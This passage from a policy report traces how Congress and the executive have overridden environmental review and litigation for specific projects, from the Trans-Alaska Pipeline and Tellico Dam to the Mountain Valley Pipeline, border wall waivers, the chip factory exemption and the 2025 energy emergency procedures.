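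The Senate adopted the amendment on July 17, 49–48 by the League's count. The Senate Historical Office lists a tie that Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the same day. The 49–49 tie probably came on a follow-up motion to reconsider the amendment, which would make the two records compatible. Agnew's vote kept the amendment in the bill.

John Dellenback, a Republican from Oregon, proposed the less drastic step of keeping NEPA lawsuits over the pipeline but making the courts hear them faster. The House rejected this on August 2 by 221 votes to 198, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 302*.

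| Date in 1973 | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 13 | Senate | Study the Canadian route first | Rejected, 29–61 |
| July 17 | Senate | Bar further court review (Gravel) | Adopted, 49–48, then upheld by Agnew's vote |
| July 17 | Senate | Pass the bill | Passed, 77–20 |
| August 2 | House | Keep NEPA lawsuits but speed them up | Rejected, 198–221 |
| August 2 | House | Pass the bill | Passed, 356–60 |
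| November 12 | House | Approve the final version | Approved, 361–14 |
| November 13 | Senate | Approve the final version | Approved, 80–5 |

Arab oil producers began their embargo against the United States in October, three months after Agnew's vote. Both chambers had already voted to cut off NEPA suits, so the embargo did not produce the override. But worry about energy had been growing for months, and some gasoline stations had run short of fuel that summer.

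The embargo helped the bill through its last stage. The White House budget director had warned of a possible veto over unrelated provisions, including one that strengthened the Federal Trade Commission. President Nixon still signed the bill on November 16. In *Remarks on Signing a Bill Authorizing the Trans-Alaska Oil Pipeline*, Nixon (1973) said that the energy crisis outweighed these objections, but that the pipeline would not help with that year's shortage.

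*Resources* concluded that "pressures of the moment" had decided the outcome, rather than a careful weighing of costs and benefits. That is a fair account of the autumn, but in July and August, before the embargo, members had already voted down specific alternatives, including the Canadian study and faster lawsuits.

### What the act did

The override is in section 203 of *Public Law 93-153* (1973). Congress combined several of the devices described earlier, so that a challenger who got past one would meet another:

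- **Existing review:** Agencies could approve the pipeline described in the March 1972 impact statement without any further action under NEPA.
- **Permits:** Congress directed the interior secretary and other federal officials to issue every authorization the pipeline needed. They could also waive procedural requirements in other laws.
- **Lawsuits:** Courts could not review those approvals, except for claims that section 203 was invalid, that an official had violated someone's constitutional rights, or that an official had gone beyond the powers in the act.
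- **Deadlines:** A challenge to section 203 itself had to come within 60 days of its enactment. Other permitted claims had to come within 60 days of the official's action.
- **Remedies:** A court could not block a permit until it reached a final judgment, and any appeal went straight to the Supreme Court.

These limits left opponents few grounds to sue. They could no longer argue in court that the impact statement had underestimated the risk of a spill, however strong their evidence. They could still have sued if Morton had approved a second pipeline that the statement did not describe, because the act did not authorize one. Congress also answered the question that the appeals court had left open, declaring that a line through Canada might be needed later but "should not be regarded as an alternative" to the Alaskan one.

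The override depended on the impact statement, which Congress used to define the project. Congress also cited the government's "extensive" studies as a reason for ending the dispute. Had Congress acted in 1970, it would have had no statement to rely on, and the companies would probably have buried far more of the pipe. Exempting a newly announced project from NEPA would be riskier, since nobody would yet have studied the site.

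Bob Eckhardt, a Texas Democrat, objected in the House to giving the companies "blanket authority to escape the limitations of NEPA" for the life of the line, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Alaskan Pipeline Development* (1973). His amendment failed, but the exemption in the final act covered only construction and initial operation at full capacity, and Title I limited the right-of-way to 30 years. The Interior Department wrote a new impact statement before renewing the right-of-way.

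Section 203 dealt with federal approvals, which was nearly enough to let the pipeline proceed because Alaska's government supported it. The state wanted the oil revenue, had joined the lawsuit on the pipeline's side, and had agreed to seek the right-of-way for the northern road. A state that opposed the project could have obstructed it in ways the act did not address.

### Safety and liability terms

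The pipeline's owners accepted stricter liability for damage in return for protection from lawsuits over the permits. The act made them strictly liable for up to $50 million per incident, which meant that victims did not have to prove that anyone was careless. Above that amount, ordinary negligence rules applied. While claims were pending, the interior secretary could order the owners to give emergency aid to Alaska Natives who had lost fish or game. The owners also had to pay for cleaning up pollution.

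For tanker spills, the act set a strict liability limit of $100 million per incident. The ship's owner and operator covered the first $14 million, and a fund financed by a fee of five cents on each barrel loaded at Valdez paid the rest. Congress also ordered the Coast Guard to set up a traffic control system for ships in Prince William Sound, the route between Valdez and the open sea.

The permits still carried environmental and safety conditions. Federal officials had to include the terms that other laws would have required, and they could suspend work to protect public health or the environment. This authority mattered in 1976, when investigators found that contractors had falsified X-rays of welds. The companies had to recheck and repair thousands of welds before they could start the pipeline.

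The Act's liability terms for tankers proved inadequate. In March 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Exxon spent about $2 billion on the cleanup alone, many times the 1973 limit. Congress responded in 1990 by moving future tanker claims to the Oil Pollution Act and raising the pipeline owners' strict liability limit to $350 million.

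### From signature to first oil

The Interior Department granted the right-of-way on January 23, 1974, 68 days after Nixon signed the act. Crews started on the northern road that April and laid the first pipe in March 1975. Oil entered the line on June 20, 1977, three years and seven months after the signing. It reached Valdez at the end of July, after an explosion at a pump station had killed a worker and interrupted the flow.

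Nobody can say how much of this speed came from the override. If Congress had only widened the right-of-way, the NEPA claims would have gone back to the appeals court. A ruling for the government might have delayed the companies by a few months, while an order to study the Canadian route properly could have delayed them by a year or more. The act could not undo the delay from more than three and a half years of litigation. The companies were also unusually ready to build, because they had a design and a customer for the oil, and most of the pipe was already in Alaska.

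The act did little to control the cost. In 1968 the companies' planners estimated $863 million for a line carrying 500,000 barrels a day, or $1.046 billion for one carrying 1.2 million, according to *Lessons Learned from Constructing the Trans-Alaska Oil Pipeline* (1978), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. In testimony to Congress, GAO put the final cost at about $7.8 billion, more than seven times the estimate for the higher-capacity line. A later GAO audit, *Some Small Purchase Procurements at FERC Were Not Well Managed* (1983), used a figure of $9.4 billion.

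Delay and inflation account for part of the cost increase. But in *Planning and Construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline* (1977), GAO blamed the low estimates on inexperience, poor information about the sites and too little allowance for surprises. Costs also rose after the lawsuits ended. By December 1977 the project was about $1.5 billion over a budget set during construction, mostly because the work took 19.8 million more labor hours than planned.

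### The gas pipeline

Congress soon tried to speed up a second pipeline from Prudhoe Bay, for natural gas. In the Alaska Natural Gas Transportation Act of 1976, it found that the other states were short of gas and that building a line quickly was in the national interest. The act set a timetable for federal regulators to compare rival proposals and for the president to choose one, subject to approval by Congress. After that approval, agencies had to issue permits as early as practicable, challengers had 60 days to sue, and courts could not question the adequacy of the environmental impact statements.

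President Carter chose a gas pipeline route along the Alaska Highway and through Canada in September 1977, and Congress approved it within weeks. The legal process had worked as planned, but the sponsors could not raise the money. GAO's *Issues Relating to the Proposed Alaska Highway Gas Pipeline Project* (1979) described a privately financed project that was already late and might need federal help. The plant to clean and chill the gas could alone cost about $2 billion. In its full report, GAO warned that this cost could make the gas too expensive to sell, and lenders would not finance a pipeline without buyers for its gas.

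The estimated cost of the whole gas pipeline system rose from roughly $10 billion to more than $40 billion by 1982. Meanwhile, Congress had begun to lift price controls on gas, companies drilled more wells in the other states, and the shortage became a surplus. In 1981 Congress allowed the sponsors to start charging gas customers before the whole line was finished, but lenders still held back. The sponsors shelved the Alaskan section but built sections farther south, which carried Canadian gas. In 2004 Congress offered up to $18 billion in loan guarantees for another attempt, but cheap shale gas then undercut it, and no company built the line.

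The oil companies lacked little besides legal permission, while the gas sponsors had permission but could not sell the gas at a price that would repay their lenders. An override can finish a project when permission is the main thing missing, and Congress later used many of the same devices for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which was also well advanced when it acted. But two pipelines are too few to establish how often overrides succeed. The oil project might have survived its NEPA case without one, and the gas project failed before lawsuits could delay it. They also faced different markets, since the price of oil roughly quadrupled around the time of the embargo while the gas shortage disappeared. The gas pipeline is the closer precedent for a data center that has its permits but must wait years for turbines.

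## The Mountain Valley Pipeline and the courts' treatment of single-project laws

Since the Alaska pipeline, Congress has also allowed projects that courts had stopped to proceed. In 1979 it exempted the Tellico Dam in Tennessee from the Endangered Species Act, and in 2023 it approved the Mountain Valley Pipeline, which carries gas through West Virginia and Virginia. Both projects were well advanced, and Congress attached the overrides to bills it could not easily reject. The Supreme Court has generally let Congress end pending lawsuits this way, as long as it changes the law rather than telling judges how to apply existing law.

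### Tellico Dam

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, began building a dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973, the year Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, a biologist found a three-inch fish called the snail darter in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. The Interior Department listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and the dam's opponents sued.

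TVA argued that Congress had already approved finishing the dam by continuing to fund it. Congress had appropriated another $29 million in 1975, after TVA told it about the fish, according to *Tellico Dam Project (Snail Darters) and Supreme Court Case*. In June 1978 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against TVA. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost", and that funding a dam did not implicitly repeal the Endangered Species Act. After that ruling, a project's backers in Congress needed an explicit exemption.

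Congress responded that autumn by creating the Endangered Species Committee, a group of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", that can exempt a project even if it would wipe out a species. To grant an exemption, the committee had to find that the project had no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweighed those of other options, and that it was in the public interest. Congress gave the committee 90 days to decide on Tellico and on Grayrocks, a Wyoming dam that would supply cooling water for coal-fired power plants.

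The committee exempted Grayrocks on January 23, 1979, on condition that its builders limit their water use and pay $7.5 million to protect whooping crane habitat downstream. It unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the staff had found that finishing the dam would bring an economic return comparable to that of restoring the river. Charles Schultze, President Carter's chief economist, said the dam was 95% complete and still not worth the cost of finishing.

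Tennessee's members of Congress then bypassed the committee. In June 1979 the House added a clause to a spending bill that exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act and every other federal law. According to the League of Conservation Voters, the House approved the clause by voice vote, without debate and without most members knowing. The Senate removed it in July, but the House voted 258–156 to keep it, and the Senate accepted it in September, 48–44. Carter signed the bill with regret. When Cherokee plaintiffs sued to protect graves and sacred sites in the valley, an appeals court held that the clause barred all but their constitutional claims, which the court also rejected.

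TVA closed the dam's gates that November. The snail darter survived in other rivers, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022.

### The pipeline and the Fourth Circuit

The Mountain Valley Pipeline carries gas 303 miles from northwestern West Virginia to southern Virginia. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses interstate gas pipelines, approved it in October 2017. Its developers expected to finish it in 2018 for about $3.5 billion.

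The Mountain Valley Pipeline needed approvals to cross a national forest, streams and the habitat of protected fish. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Richmond, vacated approvals from the Bureau of Land Management, the Forest Service, the Army Corps of Engineers and state regulators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Litigation Tests Congress's Power to Limit Federal Court Jurisdiction* (2023). The same three judges decided most of these cases, and the company argued that this could look unfair. In a court brief, Appalachian Voices (2023), one of the groups that sued, counted at least eight rulings that agencies had broken the law in permitting the pipeline.

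In February 2022 the Fourth Circuit threw out the government's opinion on how the pipeline would affect two endangered fish, one of them another darter. The judges acknowledged that the pipeline was "mostly finished" but quoted the "whatever the cost" passage from the Tellico ruling. According to Roll Call, the company said the project was 94% complete, while the advocacy group Oil Change International calculated 56% if the count included restoring the land.

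Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, cast a decisive vote for the Inflation Reduction Act in August 2022, and Democratic leaders promised in return to take up a permitting bill. His bill would have approved the pipeline and moved lawsuits over it to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., known as the D.C. Circuit. Many Republicans were unwilling to help Manchin. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told Roll Call that Congress should not be approving or rejecting pipelines at all. Manchin withdrew the permitting bill from a stopgap spending bill in September. In December the Senate split 47–47 on adding a revised version to a defense bill, short of the 60 votes it needed.

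The pipeline's supporters succeeded six months later because they had a bill that Congress had to pass. By late May 2023 the Treasury was days from being unable to pay the government's bills, and party leaders included the pipeline in their deal to suspend the debt limit. Kaine forced a vote on removing the pipeline provision and lost, 30–69. Bloomberg Law's *Manchin's Gas Pipeline Enjoys Rare Legal Protection in Debt Deal* (2023) compared this with Tellico, where President Carter reluctantly accepted one project to protect a larger agenda. The comparison fits President Biden less well, because his energy secretary had written to FERC in April to support the pipeline.

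### Section 324, clause by clause

The override is section 324 of the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which Biden signed on June 3, 2023. It takes up just over a page of *118th Congress Public Law 5*.

Subsection (a) defines the pipeline by its FERC docket numbers, so the section applies to no other project. In subsection (b), Congress declares that finishing the pipeline is "required in the national interest".

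Subsection (c) ratifies every federal approval necessary for "construction and initial operation at full capacity", the same limit Congress used for the Alaska pipeline in 1973. The ratification applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it cures any violation of NEPA or the Endangered Species Act. Congress also ordered the agencies to keep the approvals in force, which prevents a later administration from simply revoking them.

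Subsection (d) gave the Army 21 days to issue the remaining permits for crossing streams and wetlands, which Congress could not ratify because they did not exist yet. In April the Fourth Circuit had also vacated West Virginia's water-quality certificate, the kind that New York refused to the Constitution Pipeline. The Army Corps normally needs this certificate before it can issue such a permit, but section 324 let it proceed without waiting for a new one. It issued the permit on June 23, a day before the deadline.

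Section 324(e) bars every court from reviewing the approvals, even in lawsuits already under way. The bar also covers approvals that state agencies grant under federal law, such as water-quality certificates. Only the D.C. Circuit may hear a claim that section 324 is invalid or that an agency has exceeded the authority it grants, so the pipeline's opponents could not take a constitutional challenge to the Fourth Circuit. Subsection (f) overrides any conflicting statute, regulation or judicial decision.

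Section 324's protection ends once the pipeline is running at full capacity. Lawyers for the company and the government agreed in court that people could still sue over a new branch line, or over a leak or explosion. The section also does not cover Southgate, the developers' planned extension. When opponents challenged FERC's decision to give Southgate more time, the D.C. Circuit reviewed that decision under ordinary law in a 2025 opinion by Judge Edwards.

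### From the stays to the first gas

Two days after Biden signed the act, the company asked the Fourth Circuit to dismiss the remaining lawsuits. On July 10 and 11, the court issued three stays that suspended the approvals and gave no reasons. The company asked the Supreme Court to lift the stays, with support from the Biden administration and the House of Representatives. According to the U.S. government (2023), the company told the justices that it had to resume work by July 26 to finish that year. On July 27, while the Fourth Circuit was hearing arguments in the case, the Supreme Court lifted the stays, also without giving reasons.

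The Fourth Circuit dismissed the lawsuits on August 11, 2023, in *Appalachian Voices v. United States Department of the Interior*. Judge Wynn explained that ratification had made the claims moot, meaning that the court had no live dispute to decide. Congress had separately removed the court's jurisdiction. The environmental groups' only reply was that section 324 was unconstitutional, and the court held that only the D.C. Circuit could consider that argument.

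Judge Gregory agreed that the court had to dismiss the cases but called section 324 "a blueprint for the construction of a natural gas pipeline by legislative fiat". He feared that Congress had made the court "an accessory to its deeds".

The pipeline entered service on June 14, 2024, just over a year after the act and about six months later than the company had told the Supreme Court. It cost $7.85 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Litigation had caused much of the earlier delay, but the developers had estimated the cost at about $6.6 billion shortly before the act, so it rose by more than $1 billion after Congress removed the legal obstacles. Section 324 did not change safety law. The developers still had to satisfy the federal pipeline safety regulator, which had identified possible risks to the pipe's integrity, according to WTOP's *Mountain Valley Pipeline goes into service,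 starts delivering gas in Virginia* (2024).

In Equitrans Midstream's *Mountain Valley Pipeline Begins Operations* (2024), executive chairman Thomas Karam said the pipeline would not have started up without Manchin and other elected officials. Karam was thanking allies, but the claim is plausible because agencies had reissued several approvals in early 2023, before Congress acted, and environmental groups were already challenging them in the court that had vacated earlier versions.

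### When Congress changes the law and when it dictates a result

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make law and courts the power to decide cases. A law written to end one lawsuit may therefore intrude on the courts' power. The Supreme Court has clearly found such an intrusion only once, in *United States v. Klein* (1872).

*Klein* concerned property that Union forces seized and sold in the South during the Civil War. Congress let owners recover the proceeds if they had been loyal, and the Supreme Court held that a presidential pardon was enough to prove loyalty. Congress then told the courts to treat a pardon as evidence of disloyalty and to dismiss the owner's claim. The Court struck this down because Congress had left the loyalty test in place but required judges to draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and because it had interfered with the president's power to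 pardon.

More than a century later, environmental groups used *Klein* to attack a law on logging in the Pacific Northwest. They had sued to stop timber sales in old forests where the northern spotted owl lived. In 1989 Congress set new logging rules for those forests and declared that following them would satisfy the statutes at issue in two lawsuits it identified by name and case number. An appeals court found that Congress had dictated the result of those lawsuits. In *Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that Congress had given the agencies a new way to comply and that judges still had to decide whether a particular timber sale met the new rules.

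For the pipeline, this means Congress can declare the Forest Service's approval valid whatever NEPA requires, but it cannot leave NEPA unchanged and order a court to find that the Forest Service complied. The distinction makes little practical difference, because the company wins either way and a careful drafter can nearly always write a law that is permitted. In *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016), the Supreme Court upheld a law about Iranian assets that applied to a single case and left judges very little to decide.

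Jurisdiction stripping is less settled. In *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), Michigan landowner David Patchak challenged the Interior Department's decision to hold land in trust for a tribe that wanted a casino. While the case was pending, Congress ratified the decision and ordered courts to dismiss any lawsuit about the land. Four justices voted to uphold the statute, reasoning that taking away jurisdiction changes the law. Two others voted to uphold it only because they read it as restoring the government's immunity from suit. Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues dissented, arguing that Congress decides a case itself when it "manipulates jurisdictional rules" to settle the outcome.

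No reasoning won a majority in *Patchak*, but the justices were less divided over ratification. Patchak had not challenged the law's ratification provision. Justice Breyer saw no substantial argument against it, and the three dissenters suggested that it could be valid as a new legal standard. Ratification is therefore the safer basis for section 324.

### The objection and the reply

Critics of section 324 objected that Congress had picked the winner of a lawsuit. Gregory wrote in his opinion that state legislatures regularly intervened in private cases in the 1770s and 1780s, and argued that the framers created independent courts partly to stop this. Judge Thacker accepted the result but worried about the choice of court. She asked whether Congress, if it can move cases away from judges whose rulings it dislikes, could do the same to any court it considers too political.

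The U.S. House of Representatives answered in its brief to the Supreme Court that the environmental groups' claims existed only because Congress had passed NEPA and the other statutes. It argued that Congress could have approved the pipeline itself instead of leaving the decision to agencies, so it could also confirm what the agencies had done, and that nothing in the Constitution requires a law to cover more than one project. The House also quoted a 2010 article by the law professor Howard Wasserman, who had found that every later challenge based on *Klein* had failed. Wasserman nevertheless joined a brief supporting the environmental groups in the Fourth Circuit.

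Existing precedent supports the House's argument, at least on ratification. Thacker's concern about choosing courts is harder to dismiss, but a ruling against subsection (e) would not necessarily have helped the environmental groups, because subsection (c) had already made their claims moot. Landowners along the route challenged section 324 in the D.C. Circuit as part of a dispute over the company's power to take their land. The case did not stop the pipeline, and the Supreme Court has not issued an opinion on whether the section is constitutional.

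If courts seldom block such laws, the main limit is how often Congress can pass them. Legal scholars told Roll Call in 2022 that approving a single project was "highly unusual". The House's brief cites more examples than they mentioned, including a highway in Hawaii, a canal on the Mexican border, telescopes on an Arizona mountain and the World War II Memorial in Washington. These are still few over several decades, and Manchin needed three attempts to get the pipeline provision passed.

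### The lease sales of 2022

In the Inflation Reduction Act, Congress ordered the Interior Department to hold offshore oil and gas lease sales but did not ratify the environmental studies for them. How this affected lawsuits depended on how much Congress left the department to decide.

The department held Lease Sale 257 in the Gulf of Mexico in November 2021, but a judge canceled it over a flawed NEPA study. The act then directed the department to issue the leases to the highest bidders. In May 2023, the D.C. Circuit threw out the remaining challenge because the sale had to proceed even if it violated NEPA, according to *Congressional mandates trumped NEPA lawsuits in 2023* (Farah, 2023).

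The act also ordered three more sales by set dates, one in Alaska's Cook Inlet and two in the Gulf. Keith Hall, an energy law professor at Louisiana State University, told Farah that such a mandate "gets rid of NEPA". Kristen Monsell, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity, replied that the department could still change the terms of the sales to protect the environment. Federal judges later supported Monsell, finding in 2024 and 2025 that the studies for all three sales had violated NEPA, but the department had already held the sales. An order to act by a set date can therefore get a project started without protecting it from lawsuits, which is why section 324 also ratified the pipeline's approvals.

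The mandates also restricted an administration that wanted stronger environmental safeguards. The department tried to leave 6 million acres out of one Gulf sale to protect the endangered Rice's whale. Oil companies and Louisiana sued, and in November 2023 an appeals court ordered the sale to go ahead.

### The Endangered Species Committee in 2026

Lawsuits over the Rice's whale continued, and in March 2026 the Endangered Species Committee met to exempt oil and gas activity in the Gulf. Only about 50 of the whales remain, according to government biologists cited by PBS. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2026), the committee had met only three times before and had never used the clause it relied on this time.

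That clause requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defense secretary finds it necessary for national security. The committee does not have to weigh alternatives or benefits, which it had to do for Tellico. Secretary Pete Hegseth made the finding on March 13, and the committee voted unanimously to grant the exemption on March 31. Harvard EELP's *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf* (2026) reported that the finding focused on lawsuits by environmental groups, which Hegseth said created uncertainty that threatened military readiness.

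In June a federal judge in Maryland dismissed one of those lawsuits, a challenge to the government's analysis of how Gulf drilling affects endangered species, ruling that the exemption had made it moot (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after 'God Squad'*). Environmental groups are contesting the exemption itself in Washington, and NRDC's *First Amended Complaint for Vacatur and Declaratory Relief* (2026) also challenges Hegseth's finding. If the finding survives, a defense secretary could apply the same reasoning to other energy projects that need federal approval and face lawsuits over endangered species. Such an exemption would need no vote in Congress, though NEPA and the pollution laws would still apply.

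## Standing waiver powers, class exemptions and declared emergencies

In 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth exempted Gulf drilling under a clause that Congress wrote in 1978. Other statutes give officials standing powers to waive environmental laws. Successive administrations have used the broadest of these to build hundreds of miles of barriers on the Mexican border without environmental review. A 2024 law exempts a class of subsidized chip factories from NEPA. The emergency powers that President Trump has invoked since 2025 are narrower, and officials have used them mostly to shorten reviews or keep old power plants open.

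### The border waiver

In 1996 Congress ordered more fencing along 14 miles of the border near San Diego and let the attorney general waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act to build it. The last few miles stalled because in 2004 the California Coastal Commission objected under a federal coastal law that the waiver did not cover. Congress responded with the REAL ID Act of 2005, which it attached to a spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The act lets the homeland security secretary waive "all legal requirements" as the secretary finds necessary to build border barriers and roads quickly.

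A waiver takes effect when the secretary publishes it in the Federal Register. The secretary does not have to compare alternatives or hold a hearing first. In April 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem waived more than 25 federal laws near San Diego, including the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. She also waived all state and other laws on the same subjects, which a NEPA exemption would have left in place. An equally broad waiver for the data center on private farmland could remove both the state air permit and the county's zoning decision.

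The Constitution still applies, so the government has to pay for any private land it takes. Much of the land along the Rio Grande in Texas is private, and disputes with owners have held up construction for years.

Congress also restricted lawsuits. Opponents have 60 days to sue and can argue only that a waiver violates the Constitution. The losing side can appeal only to the Supreme Court, which may decline to hear the case.

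### How often secretaries have used it

A list kept at Ohio State University shows five waivers under President George W. Bush, all issued by Secretary Michael Chertoff. The first three covered about 64 miles in total. In April 2008 Chertoff issued two more, one for 21 miles in Hidalgo County, Texas, and the other for about 560 miles in segments along the whole border.

| Administration | Waivers | Reach |
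|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2005–2008 | 5 | 14 miles and 8 laws in the first; about 560 miles and 37 laws in the largest |
| Obama | None | Construction continued under the 2008 waivers |
| Trump, 2017–2021 | More than 20 | Segments in all four border states |
| Biden, 2023 | 1 | About 20 miles in Starr County, Texas; 26 laws |
| Trump, April 2025–July 2026 | At least 22 | All four border states, including more than 300 miles in the Big Bend region of Texas |

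President Biden had promised not to build another foot of border wall. When his administration issued its waiver in October 2023, he said that Congress had provided the money in 2019 and had refused to let the government spend it on anything else.

Waivers became much more frequent in 2025. On October 15, Noem issued nine for stretches of border from California to Texas, according to *DHS Issues Nine Waivers for Border Wall*, a notice from the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA). *The Trump Administration's Border Wall Strategy* (Sivaraman, 2026), an Earthjustice article, called the number of waivers unprecedented. But the number overstates the area affected because several waivers overlap. The San Diego area alone received waivers in April, September and October 2025.

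Noem also used the power in new settings. A July 2025 waiver covered about 17 miles of floating barrier in Texas waters, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and an August waiver set aside 31 laws and allowed construction across 13 wildlife refuges.

Waivers do not expire. The Texas Observer reported that the first new wall of Trump's second term, near Roma in South Texas, went up under waivers from his first term.

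### How the lawsuits fared

Environmental groups and border communities challenged the waivers under Bush and in Trump's first term, arguing mainly that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an official. Trial courts rejected the argument because Congress had set a purpose and limited the power to border construction. The Supreme Court repeatedly declined to hear the cases.

The newer suits have had little more success. Presidio, a Texas town of about 3,200 people, has a levee system in the path of the wall. Its development district sued, fearing that construction would cause flooding. On August 2, 2026, a federal judge let the work proceed for the time being, finding that the district was unlikely to win (Santana, 2026, *A federal judge lets DHS proceed with a border wall*). The Tohono O'odham Nation, whose reservation in Arizona runs along the border, sued in June 2026.

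Opponents came closer to stopping construction in Big Bend, a remote region that includes a national park, than anywhere else. The department issued three waivers there in 2026, the last in July. At that point it had not specified what it would build throughout the area, according to Texas Public Radio's *DHS waives environmental laws for border barriers and roads* (2026). The Alaska pipeline's exemption, by contrast, applied only to the project described in an existing impact statement.

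A group that looks after a historic church in Ruidosa sued in April with the Center for Biological Diversity and a river guide. On October 2 a federal judge in Texas ordered construction on the Big Bend border wall to stop immediately (Pskowski, 2026, *Federal Judge Slams the Brakes on Big Bend Border Wall Construction*). The judge's October 14 opinion relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency exercises a power of great political or economic importance. Congress had authorized barriers in areas of "high illegal entry", and the judge found that entry in Big Bend was comparatively low.

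In *Application for a Stay of the Injunction*, Sauer (2026) responded for the government that agents had caught more than 89,000 people crossing illegally in Big Bend between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. The Border Patrol recorded more than 7 million encounters along the whole southern border in those years, so Big Bend had just over 1% of the total, although it covers nearly a quarter of the border.

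The Supreme Court did not decide that question in *Mullin v. Friends of the Ruidosa Church* (2026). On November 9, it put the injunction on hold because the trial judge probably had no jurisdiction. The justices reasoned that a claim that the secretary exceeded the statute is statutory, even if the plaintiff calls it constitutional. They also accepted the government's evidence that the stoppage was costing nearly half a million dollars a day. Only Justice Jackson noted a dissent. The order lasts while the government asks the Court to take the case, so it is not a final ruling.

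If the reasoning stands, opponents will have no way to enforce the "high illegal entry" limit in court. The Alaska pipeline act and section 324 both let courts hear claims that an official exceeded the authority granted. The border statute does not, even though it gives the secretary far more choice about what to build and which laws to waive.

### How much the waivers built

According to the Texas Observer, none of the hundreds of miles of wall built since 2008 had to comply with the waived laws. Near the end of Trump's first term, the administration reported finishing more than 450 miles (Greene 2026, *What's the Status of Trump's Border Wall?*). Trump had the same waiver power then as now. Sivaraman attributes the slow progress to a lack of funding from Congress and to lawsuits over the administration's use of money set aside for other purposes.

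In July 2025 Congress appropriated $46.5 billion for border barriers, more than twice all previous spending on them. The money is available until September 30, 2029, according to Greene. *DHS Claims Most Secure Border in History, Nearly 1.2 Million Deportations* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays the department's own figures, which show that by October 30, 2026, it had committed about three-quarters of the money and completed about 330 miles of barrier: 140 of primary wall, 74 of floating barrier and 116 of secondary wall. Secondary wall generally runs behind primary wall, so less than 330 miles of border is newly walled.

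### The chip factory exemption

Congress can also exempt a whole class of projects in advance, without letting officials choose which laws to set aside. It did this for chip factories in 2024 to solve a problem its own subsidies had created.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered chipmakers $39 billion to build in the United States. Most were building on private land with state and local permits, so NEPA did not apply. Federal money would have made each factory a major federal action under NEPA, even if the company had its permits and had already started construction, according to Senator Mark Kelly's office (*Building Chips in America Act*, 2024). Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, sponsored the Building Chips in America Act to prevent this.

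The bill had wide support but still took nearly 15 months. A House version dates from July 11, 2023. The Senate passed its bill that December, the House passed it on September 23, 2024, and President Biden signed it on October 2. Under the U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), a subsidy does not trigger NEPA if the project meets any one of three conditions:

- The company started the project by December 31, 2024.
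- The federal aid is a loan or loan guarantee.
- Other federal aid covers no more than 10% of the project's cost.

The same projects are also exempt from federal review of their effects on historic sites. Congress added categorical exclusions for factories that meet none of the three conditions. One covers an expansion next to similar existing work if it at most doubles the developed acreage. Congress also let the Commerce Department rely on a state's environmental study if the state's law is at least as strict as the federal one.

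The exemption covers only the subsidy, so a factory that needs NEPA review for another reason, such as a federal permit to fill wetlands, still has to go through it. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that most major sites would probably qualify by starting construction in time, but that Micron's planned complex in New York was an exception. That site contained wetlands, and Micron broke ground only in January 2026, after a full federal and state review.

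When Biden signed the act, the Commerce Department had allocated more than $35 billion to 26 projects, including $8.5 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for the Taiwanese company TSMC and $6.4 billion for Samsung, according to ThePrint. The starting date probably mattered most for the largest awards. Samsung's, for example, was roughly 16% of what the company then planned to spend in Texas, above the 10% limit.

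Supporters argued that reviews could have added years of delay to factories that already complied with environmental rules. Nobody can test that estimate now, and it was probably too high for factories already under construction, where the bigger risk was a lawsuit holding up the subsidy. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected that reviews protect workers and neighbors from chipmakers' hazardous chemicals. Its deputy legislative director, Harry Manin, said communities would now depend for protection on the government's contracts with chipmakers, which did not always provide it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Semiconductor Plant Permit Carveouts Stoke Environmental Worries* (2024). The factories still need air and water permits, but neighbors lost the public study that could have told them what those permits did not cover, and the right to sue over the study's quality.

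### The energy emergency and the 14-day review

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. An emergency declaration lets the president use emergency powers that Congress has placed in other statutes, such as the power to waive the Defense Production Act's spending conditions, but it does not itself suspend environmental law. In the same order, Trump told agencies to look for emergency procedures in their own rules and apply them to energy projects. The order covered fossil fuels, uranium, hydropower and some other sources but left out wind and solar.

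The Department of the Interior (2025) announced its procedures on April 23. A company can request them with a form letter. If the project is unlikely to cause significant harm, the department aims to finish an environmental assessment in about 14 days instead of a year. A full impact statement is supposed to take about 28 days instead of two years, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Interior plans to accelerate environmental reviews*. The public gets about 10 days instead of 45 to comment on a project that needs a full statement, according to E&E News' *Interior plan slashes environmental reviews to 1 month*. Tribes and others concerned about historic sites get seven days.

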